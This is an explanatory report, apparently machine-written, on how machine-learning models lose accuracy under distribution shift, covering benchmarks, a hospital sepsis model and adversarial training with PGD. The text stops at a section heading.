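# Robustness of machine-learning models under distribution shift: adversarial training, uncertainty estimation and federated learning

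## What changes between training and use, and what are the three defences?

In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical function, called a model, to examples with known answers, then uses it to make predictions. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays is trained on scans that doctors have labelled "pneumonia" or "clear". Hospitals then use it on other patients, often in other places and other years. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Some shifts are accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, while others are caused deliberately by someone who wants the model to fail. A robust model stays accurate despite these shifts.

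This report covers three of the many defences researchers have proposed. Adversarial training alters inputs to cause errors and trains the model on them. Uncertainty estimation measures how far to trust a prediction. Federated learning trains one model across many data holders, such as phones or hospitals, which keep their data and send only model updates.

### What ordinary training controls

Write P(x, y) for the training distribution: the probability that the source of the training data yields an input x (a scan) together with a label y (a diagnosis). Write Q(x, y) for the deployment distribution, the same thing for the data in use. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores how bad the output f(x) of a model f is when the right answer is y; the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of that score over a whole distribution:

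R(f, P) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]  and  R(f, Q) = E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

No one has access to all of P, so training minimises the average loss over the n available examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), called the empirical risk. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification. If the examples are drawn independently from P, the empirical risk approaches R(f, P) as n grows, so a model that does well on a large sample should also do well on new data from the same source. Testing on held-out examples checks whether it does.

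Q appears nowhere in that argument. When Q equals P, the data in use are in-distribution and the argument still holds. When Q differs from P, they are out-of-distribution (OOD), and R(f, Q) can be almost anything. Two models may agree on every input that P produces but disagree on inputs that only Q produces, in which case neither the training data nor the held-out test can distinguish them. Collecting more examples from P only makes the estimate of R(f, P) more precise.

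Data mostly change for mundane reasons. People who assemble a handwriting dataset may discard illegible characters, as Tamang and colleagues point out, but the model's users will still write illegibly. A model of electricity demand fitted to old records of usage and weather becomes less accurate as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose records show that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts granting loans based on footwear, all applicants wear Oxfords, without becoming any more likely to repay.

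### Types of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays put. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons is the textbook's case: the pictures look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. In label shift P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays put. During an epidemic more of a doctor's patients have the disease, while the disease produces the same symptoms as before. In concept shift P(y | x) itself changes, so that the right answer for the same input is a different one. Americans call the same fizzy drink "soda" in one region and "pop" in another, and a model that names drinks correctly in the first will be wrong in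 the second. (Usage varies here. Tamang and colleagues speak of semantic shift, and include the case where a classifier for cats and dogs gets a picture of a fox.)

If engineers know which type they face, they can sometimes correct for it. Under covariate shift, they can weight each training example by how much commoner its input is in use than in training:

R(f, Q) = E_P[ (Q(x) / P(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

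This requires inputs from Q but not their labels. Under label shift, the weight is Q(y) / P(y), and engineers can estimate Q(y) from how often the model gives each answer in use and its known error rates in training. Concept shift has no comparable fix because the old labels are now wrong, so someone has to collect new ones.

The covariate correction fails when an input can occur in use but never occurred in training, because P(x) is then zero and the weight is infinite. This is roughly the situation with photographs and cartoons, the standard illustration of covariate shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift to require that every input that can occur in use was also possible in training.

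### Groups and spurious features

A model's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if no new kinds of case appear. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases from group A and 70% of cases from group B. If 90% of cases come from A and 10% from B, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. If the same model is used where 40% come from A and 60% from B, and its accuracy within each group stays the same, its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%.

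For this reason researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Here it is 70% before and after the move, and no mixture of A and B can push overall accuracy below that. This guarantee covers only the groups that researchers measured, and it holds only as long as the cases inside each group stay the same.

Low accuracy on particular groups often comes from spurious features, which are cues that go with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of blood from patients but found healthy older men harder to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups with near-perfect accuracy, because the students differed from the patients in age, hormone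 levels, diet, exercise and drinking. Those differences would not help the test tell healthy older men from those with the disease, which was its purpose.

This anecdote names no company and gives no figures, but the mechanism is general. Ordinary training does not favour a sign of the disease over a sign of being twenty if both lower the empirical risk equally well. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem either, because its healthy samples would have come from the same campus. Healthy older men were a group with a share of zero in P and a large share in Q.

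### Why no method handles every shift

In general, a method cannot work out how to handle new inputs just by looking at how they differ from the old ones. The textbook's argument compares a world in which nothing has changed since training with one in which everyone has swapped the words "cat" and "dog". A classifier that is right 95% of the time in the first world is right 5% of the time in the second. The pictures are identical in both, so unlabelled pictures cannot show which world the classifier is in.

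Nobody swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in practice, but the same problem arises in ordinary settings. In an invented clinic, everyone with a certain disease has a fever, and so does a quarter of everyone else. Of every 100 patients in the training data, 20 are ill. The model is a simple rule that declares a patient ill if they have a fever, and it is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 40% to 70%. This has at least two possible explanations. The disease may be spreading (label shift), or nearby practices may have begun referring their feverish patients to this clinic, while a patient with a fever is exactly as likely to have the disease as before (covariate shift).

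| Per 100 patients | Training data | Outbreak | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, ill | 20 | 60 | 35 |
| Fever, not ill | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| No fever, not ill | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors made by the rule | 20 | 10 | 35 |

Both scenarios fit the training data and produce 70 fevers in 100 patients. The rule's accuracy rises to 90% in the outbreak but drops to 65% with the referrals. An analyst using label-shift weights will compute 10 errors, while one using covariate-shift weights will compute 35. Neither can tell from the unlabelled records which estimate is right.

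Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on Q can be determined from P(x, y) and Q(x) only if these, together with the assumptions about the shift, leave a single possible Q(y | x). Estimating a model's accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible model. Their example is a continuous version of the clinic, with two overlapping bell curves whose proportions change. They say that the covariate-shift and label-shift error rates differ there for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The rates coincide if the two classes were equally common in training and the classifier cuts exactly halfway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds, because one classifier with two possible error rates is enough to prove it.

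In practice, labels from Q can still show which shift has occurred. Testing a few dozen feverish patients would show that either about 86% of them have the disease (outbreak) or about half do (referrals). An assumption about Q can also be useful even if it doesn't always hold. Garg and colleagues propose predicting accuracy from a model's confidence, a method that beat earlier ones on many real datasets, though they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. So it makes sense to ask what any defence assumes about Q and how often that assumption holds.

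### When an opponent chooses the shift

The shifts so far are natural, meaning that nobody designed them to cause errors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions well-known cases in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. In the notation above, the opponent replaces each x with x + δ, which creates a new distribution Q. As in covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. However, a new scanner is unrelated to the model's weaknesses, whereas an opponent chooses δ after studying f, or at least after testing inputs on it. The lender's applicants in their new Oxfords fall between these two cases.

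To say anything definite about such an opponent, one needs a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. The "how much" is the perturbation budget, ε. For images a common choice limits the change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 steps, which people barely notice. A sticker on a stop sign breaks that limit, since it changes a few pixels a lot, and a defence built for the pixel budget gives no guarantee against it. The expected loss against an opponent with budget ε is

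E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The average over inputs is still there, but inside it stands a worst case.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model gets 940 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 440 of those, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 50%. A better attack within the same budget may cause more errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. Vassilev and colleagues say that the defences in use are mostly empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and that new attacks may defeat them.

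### NIST's names for the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose vocabulary is a convenient common reference. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, Hamin and four co-authors' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the kind of learning method, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, roughly AI that carries out tasks by taking its own actions. The draft uses "SI" in place of "AI". An executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" in official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

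The 2025 edition uses the same headings, and the definitions below come from it. The stage of the attack matters most here. An evasion attack happens at deployment, when the attacker alters the inputs but not the model. Adversarial examples belong to this class. A poisoning attack happens during training. In data poisoning the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, and in model poisoning the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. Evasion therefore moves Q away from P, while poisoning corrupts the sample meant to represent P, so the model can fail even if the world has not changed. Backdoor poisoning combines the two, because the attacker plants a pattern in some training samples and later adds it to an input to trigger the error.

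The taxonomy divides attackers' goals into integrity violations (the model gives the answers the attacker wants), availability breakdowns (other users can't get reliable service) and privacy compromises (the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model). It also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the replies. Vassilev and colleagues defend the white-box assumption, which may seem unrealistic, as a way of testing a system against the worst case. It also spares the defender from relying on a secret that might leak.

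### What each defence alters

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training loss on each example with the largest loss that a search over permitted changes to that example can find. Uncertainty estimation changes the model's output to a probability meant to match how often the model is right, a set of possible answers, or a refusal to answer. The model may make as many mistakes as before, and the benefit depends on somebody acting on the warning. Federated learning trains on a mixture of many clients' distributions instead of a single P. The clients, such as phones or hospitals, send updates to a server, which combines them.

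Each of the three defences relies on an assumption about Q. Adversarial training is likely to help if the inputs in use differ from inputs like those in training by no more than the perturbation budget, or if robustness to such changes extends to other kinds of change. A warning based on uncertainty is useful only if the signals that accompanied errors under P also accompany errors under Q. A federated model depends on Q resembling the data distribution of one of its clients, or a mixture of its clients' distributions.

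Unlike the other two defences, federated learning was designed to protect privacy and reduce communication, not to make models robust. It lets a model learn from data that stay where they are. It may still help with natural shift if, for example, fifty hospitals together have more kinds of scanner and patient than any one of them has. Against an attacker it looks worse at first sight, because every client sends updates that go into the shared model. Vassilev and colleagues find that model poisoning is most prevalent in two settings, one of which is federated learning.

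## How much accuracy do models lose when the data change?

To judge whether a defence helps, we need to know how well a model does without it. Researchers usually train a model in the ordinary way, then test it on held-out data from P and on data from some Q. A defence has to reduce the drop in accuracy between the two tests. Depending on Q, that drop can be negligible, or it can leave the model no more accurate than random guessing.

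### Three kinds of test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, called ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site, that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They ran dozens of existing models on 10,000 of the new images, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44%.

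A drop of that size is too large to be chance, because accuracy measured on 10,000 images is uncertain by only about one point either way. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Newer models might also have become fitted to the original test set, because researchers had reused it for almost a decade and kept whichever designs scored best. But the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs, and they tended to lose slightly less than the older ones.

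The meaning of "harder" is unclear here. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, so the new images are not harder for humans. However, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was constructed and put the corrected drop at 3.6%. If that estimate is right, most of the original drop came from how the researchers selected the new images.

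Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the ImageNet photographs on purpose. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions. The software that applies them takes no account of the model, so the test measures average performance under ordinary damage and not the worst case that an attacker would look for. For a model f and a corruption c, the score compares error rates E with AlexNet's, summed over the strengths s:

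CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's corruption error is 100% by definition, and that of the later network ResNet-50 is 76.7%. ResNet-50 thus makes about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, compared with 45% fewer on clean ones (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first. Suppose an old network gets 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones wrong, while a new one gets 20% and 64% wrong. The new network's corruption error is 64/80 = 0.8, but its error rises by 44 points on corrupted images while the old network's rises by 40, so its relative score is 44/40 = 1.1. By the relative measure, networks became slightly less robust between AlexNet and ResNet.

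In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of shifts that occur in real applications, with help from specialists who work with such data. They also pointed out that the usual way of measuring the loss is flawed, because the new data may be harder for any model. If a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields does worse on North American ones, the reason may be that wheat grows more densely there, which would also make the task harder for a model trained there. To isolate the effect of the shift, they kept the test fields fixed and compared the European model with one trained on photographs from both continents. They had enough data to make this kind of comparison for four of the ten datasets. The table gives six of their results, in per cent.

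| Dataset and task | What changes | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Same test source for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat: find wheat heads | Europe to North America | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| FMoW: land use from satellite images (worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment from cell images | New laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
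| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Average to worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | No |
| Py150: code completion | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in the WILDS benchmark only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out others they had examined, including driving scenes from different places and Yelp reviews from different users and years, because the shift did little harm. WILDS is therefore good evidence of how much performance can drop under natural shift, but not of how often such large drops occur.

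### Accuracy on the line

In the ImageNetV2 experiment, a model's old score almost determined its new one. A straight line fits the results closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% accuracy on the original test should thus get about 68.6% on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to see how widely this pattern holds. They plotted each model's accuracy on P against its accuracy on Q, after stretching both axes near 0% and 100%. On eight of the ten main pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line, with R² above 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit). Old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern neural networks. More training data from P, longer training or different settings only moved a model along the line.

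Existing theory didn't predict this. It guarantees only that a model's accuracies on P and Q differ by no more than some measure of the distance between the two distributions, so when that distance is large, almost any pattern is consistent with the theory.

The line changes what counts as evidence for a defence. A new method may raise accuracy on Q merely because it produces a better model all round, which other improvements would have done equally well. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the distance above the line:

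ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

where β(x) is the accuracy on Q that the line predicts for an ordinary model with accuracy x on P. Take the ImageNetV2 line again, and an invented model with 80% on the old test and 71% on the new one. The prediction is 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A second model with 85% and 74.2% does better on the new images, but the line already predicts about 74.2%, so its effective robustness is zero.

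A method can also raise ρ while lowering the model's accuracy on both tests, as adversarial training does on some video frames. So Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on Q from adding the method to an existing model. A useful method should improve both ρ and relative robustness.

Of the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, 86 used some technique meant to increase robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning that accuracy on the changed data was no higher than the model's accuracy on the original test set would predict. Doing well on artificial corruptions was at best a weak sign of doing well on natural changes. The main approach that helped was training on much larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet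 categories scored 2.1 percentage points above its predicted accuracy and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above theirs, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.23 points below.

Accuracy on new data does not always follow this line. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on held-out slides from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. The task has two classes, so the worst models did about as well as chance, which could not be predicted from their held-out accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise to small images also weakened the relationship, and on wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others.

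The slope can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this. Intuitively, a model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by giving weight to irrelevant features, which does little harm on P but causes errors once those features change. These conditions are not unusual in hospital records, so it is risky to assume without checking that a medical model sits on a line.

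### A sepsis model in hospital use

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals have installed a model from Epic, a US maker of medical-records software, that scores patients' risk of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version had fixed coefficients, so it did not adapt to the hospital using it.

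Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. Scores that flag a patient after a clinician has already intervened give staff no new information, and the researchers excluded them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

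Wong and colleagues' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

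It is not known how much of the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 is due to distribution shift, because the two sides measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, attributed the discrepancy to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports. The definitions also differed over when sepsis begins, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A different definition can change the AUC even when the patients are the same. Excluding late scores will also lower it if the model does best on people whom doctors are already treating. Isolating the effect of shift would require the comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend, with a second model trained on Michigan patients under Michigan's definition and tested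 on the same stays. If that model also scored about 0.63, the low score would have to be due to the difficulty of the task.

Later studies make it likely that accuracy depends on the hospital, but they don't settle how much. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combines three studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index is 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. Some of that variation may come from differences in method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version and criticizes the common practice of assessing the model only patient by patient, although it issues repeated predictions during a stay.

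In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which trains on local data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The effect of local training can't be isolated from these figures, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition at the same time. Local training may well explain the results, since it is an obvious way to address shift between hospitals. The new version's performance still varied a lot between institutions, and it produced many false alarms.

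### Specialised methods against plain training

Training methods designed for distribution shift usually require a record of which hospital, region or camera each training example came from. Koh and colleagues tried three of these methods on WILDS. CORAL penalises differences between sources in the statistics of the network's internal features, IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier for each source, and Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever source currently has the highest loss.

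All three methods helped on the online comments, where plain training had 56% accuracy on the worst group and Group DRO reached 70%. On almost all the other datasets they did no better than plain training, and sometimes much worse. On the cell images, for example, IRM reduced accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%. The comments differ from most of the other datasets in that every group in the test also appears in training, so a method can target the groups it will be tested on. This isn't possible when the test data come from a new hospital.

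Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that earlier successes owed much to uneven comparisons, since papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. Choosing the model is difficult because every method has settings to tune, and a developer who tunes them on data from Q uses information that a real user would lack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. They used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets under three such rules, and found that carefully implemented plain training matched the best results on every dataset.

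Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test distributions from eight datasets, over 100,000 models in all. Some pairs combined several shifts, such as a new kind of image and a spurious feature. Combined shifts usually harmed performance more than single ones. Simple data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, performed best overall, on both artificial and real-world datasets. They also found that a model that handles one shift better tends to handle others better.

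### Tests with a dial

Most of these tests use a single strength of shift, which can hide a sharp drop in accuracy when the shift gets slightly stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits in ten steps and trained small networks on only the clean images and those from the first step. Among the networks given standard training, those that did best at step 4 averaged 78% accuracy there, but 48% at step 5 and 27% at step 6.

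Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built a similar test, *CNS-Bench*, with more realistic pictures. They used an image generator with a small add-on trained for each category and each kind of change. Increasing the add-on's strength can take a scene from light snowfall to an object almost buried in snow. The test covers 14 changes, eight of style and six of weather, at five strengths. An automatic filter removes pictures in which the object has been lost, and in a user study about 1% of such failures remained.

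In a test of more than 40 image classifiers, the ranking sometimes depended on how strongly the pictures were changed. When pictures were given the style of a painting, one standard vision transformer (a common type of image network) did better than its competitors at low strength and worse at high strength. With cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. Errors built up slowly as snow increased, but many cartoon-style pictures were first misclassified at about the same strength, perhaps because the models labelled them "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. An average over all strengths would hide these differences, so a buyer whose cameras will face heavy snow needs the accuracy for heavy snow.

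The image generator has biases from its training data, so increasing the snow in a picture may also change other things. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended change.

### The rivals: augmentation, broader data and adaptation in use

The three defences in this report have alternatives that need fewer resources or are more familiar. Of these, augmentation has the strongest recent support, from Jeon and colleagues, but older experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues show its limits. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and it got 63.9% of them wrong. Training on heavily distorted copies of the photographs reduced this to 53.2%. When they trained models on shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shopfronts in France, error rates roughly doubled,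 and no form of augmentation helped much. Distorting pictures teaches a network to rely less on fine texture, which helps it recognise objects in embroidery, but doesn't show it how French shopfronts differ from American ones. Augmentation also depends on knowing which alterations leave the right answer unchanged, which is easy for photographs but much harder for a patient's blood results.

Another option is pretraining, which means training on broader data before the task itself. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, found that only three of the models they compared had high ImageNet accuracy and kept at least 90% of it under natural shift. All three had learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion images paired with text. Only one of them, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, could also be tested on artificially damaged images. It kept 94% of its accuracy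 under natural shift but only 68% on the damaged images.

Part of this success may come from overlap between the training and test data. A collection of that size probably contains sketches and clip art, in which case a test on sketches is hardly out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same objection to models pretrained on Instagram, which has many artistic renditions, while ImageNet excludes them. The overlap hardly matters to someone who only wants a working model, because broadening the training distribution until it covers the test distribution is a good solution. It does matter when the test distribution includes something that nobody collected. Li and colleagues found that even a mild shift could sharply reduce CLIP's accuracy if that kind of shift was rare in its pretraining data.

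Evidence from 2025 suggests that the pretraining method matters as well as the amount of data. Dünkel and colleagues compared versions of one network by their error relative to AlexNet's, so lower scores are better. The version trained on ImageNet with labels scored 0.926, and pretraining on a much larger labelled dataset improved this to 0.722. Three other versions used only the standard ImageNet images but began with self-supervised training, in which the network learns from images without labels. They scored 0.636, 0.669 and 0.732, so two of the three did better than the version pretrained on the larger dataset.

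Test-time adaptation leaves training unchanged and keeps adjusting the model while it is in use. The new inputs have no labels, so many versions adjust the model to make its own predictions more definite, for example moving a 60–40 split between two answers towards 90–10. This can do harm if the favoured answer is wrong. *Towards Robust Machine Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tübingen, tested such methods over long periods of changing data. They raised accuracy at first, but many made the model worse as adaptation continued. According to the thesis, adaptation first draws the model's internal representations of similar images together, which helps, but later pushes them further and further from those of the training images. A simple baseline in the thesis avoided the decline and outperformed the other methods tested. Even a stable method has to learn from unlabelled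 inputs, though, and in the fever clinic example those inputs were not enough to tell which shift had occurred.

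## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

An attacker can greatly change a model's output by making small changes to many input features, each in the direction that pushes the output the same way. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 100 features by a weight of 0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If every feature in a photograph of a cat has the value 0.1, the score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.15 lowers them all by that much, which reduces the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5, to −0.5, and changes the output to "dog".

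In general, a linear classifier computes w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b a constant. Adding a change δ to the input adds w·δ to the score. If no feature may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one the full distance against the sign of its weight, δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). The score then falls by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this drop grows with the number of features even though the limit on each feature stays the same. Random noise does far less damage because most of it cancels out. If each of the 100 features moves up or down by 0.15 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.15, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error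 rate. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99%.

They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around any given input. This is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes between an image and its adversarial version and found many linear pieces, more than in random directions. The linear example proves that small changes can be enough to fool a model, but it may not explain why deep networks fail.

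### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, the min-max objective:

min over θ of E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. As before, the inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change to the image. The outer minimum is over the weights, which training adjusts to keep that loss low. If the inner maximum for an image is low enough, no permitted change can fool the network on that image.

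Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. Move every pixel by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction.
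3. If this takes a pixel outside the budget, move it back to the edge. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered images with their original labels.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −ε to ε. For small colour photographs Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of α = 2. Take a pixel whose random start is +3 and suppose the gradient favours darkening it throughout. Its change goes from +3 to +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, then to −9, which the projection turns into −8, and the seventh step leaves it there.

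For a linear classifier the search is unnecessary, because the worst change is known. With labels y of +1 and −1, adversarial training minimises the average of

log( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ) )

(Goodfellow and colleagues print this with y multiplying the whole exponent, which gives the wrong sign for examples labelled −1.) To get a low loss, the classifier must be right by a margin larger than ε‖w‖₁. This favours a few strong features over many weak ones. A single feature with value 1 and weight 1 also gives the cat a score of 1.0, but an attacker with a budget of 0.15 can lower that score only to 0.85.

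Adversarial training updates the weights as if the altered images were fixed, even though the attacker will respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because a small step down the ordinary gradient then also lowers the worst-case loss in the min-max problem. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since networks aren't quite smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

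They also checked whether PGD gets close to the maximum loss. Starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it ended at many different places but almost always at about the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. The experiment can't rule out a rare point with much higher loss that all the runs missed.

The main test was on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A network with ordinary training had 95.2% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained one had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD with 20 steps. Some small networks that could learn the task by ordinary training gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD. Adversarial training requires more capacity because a boundary that must keep clear of a whole box around every image has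 a more complicated shape than one that only has to separate the images.

### One step instead of many

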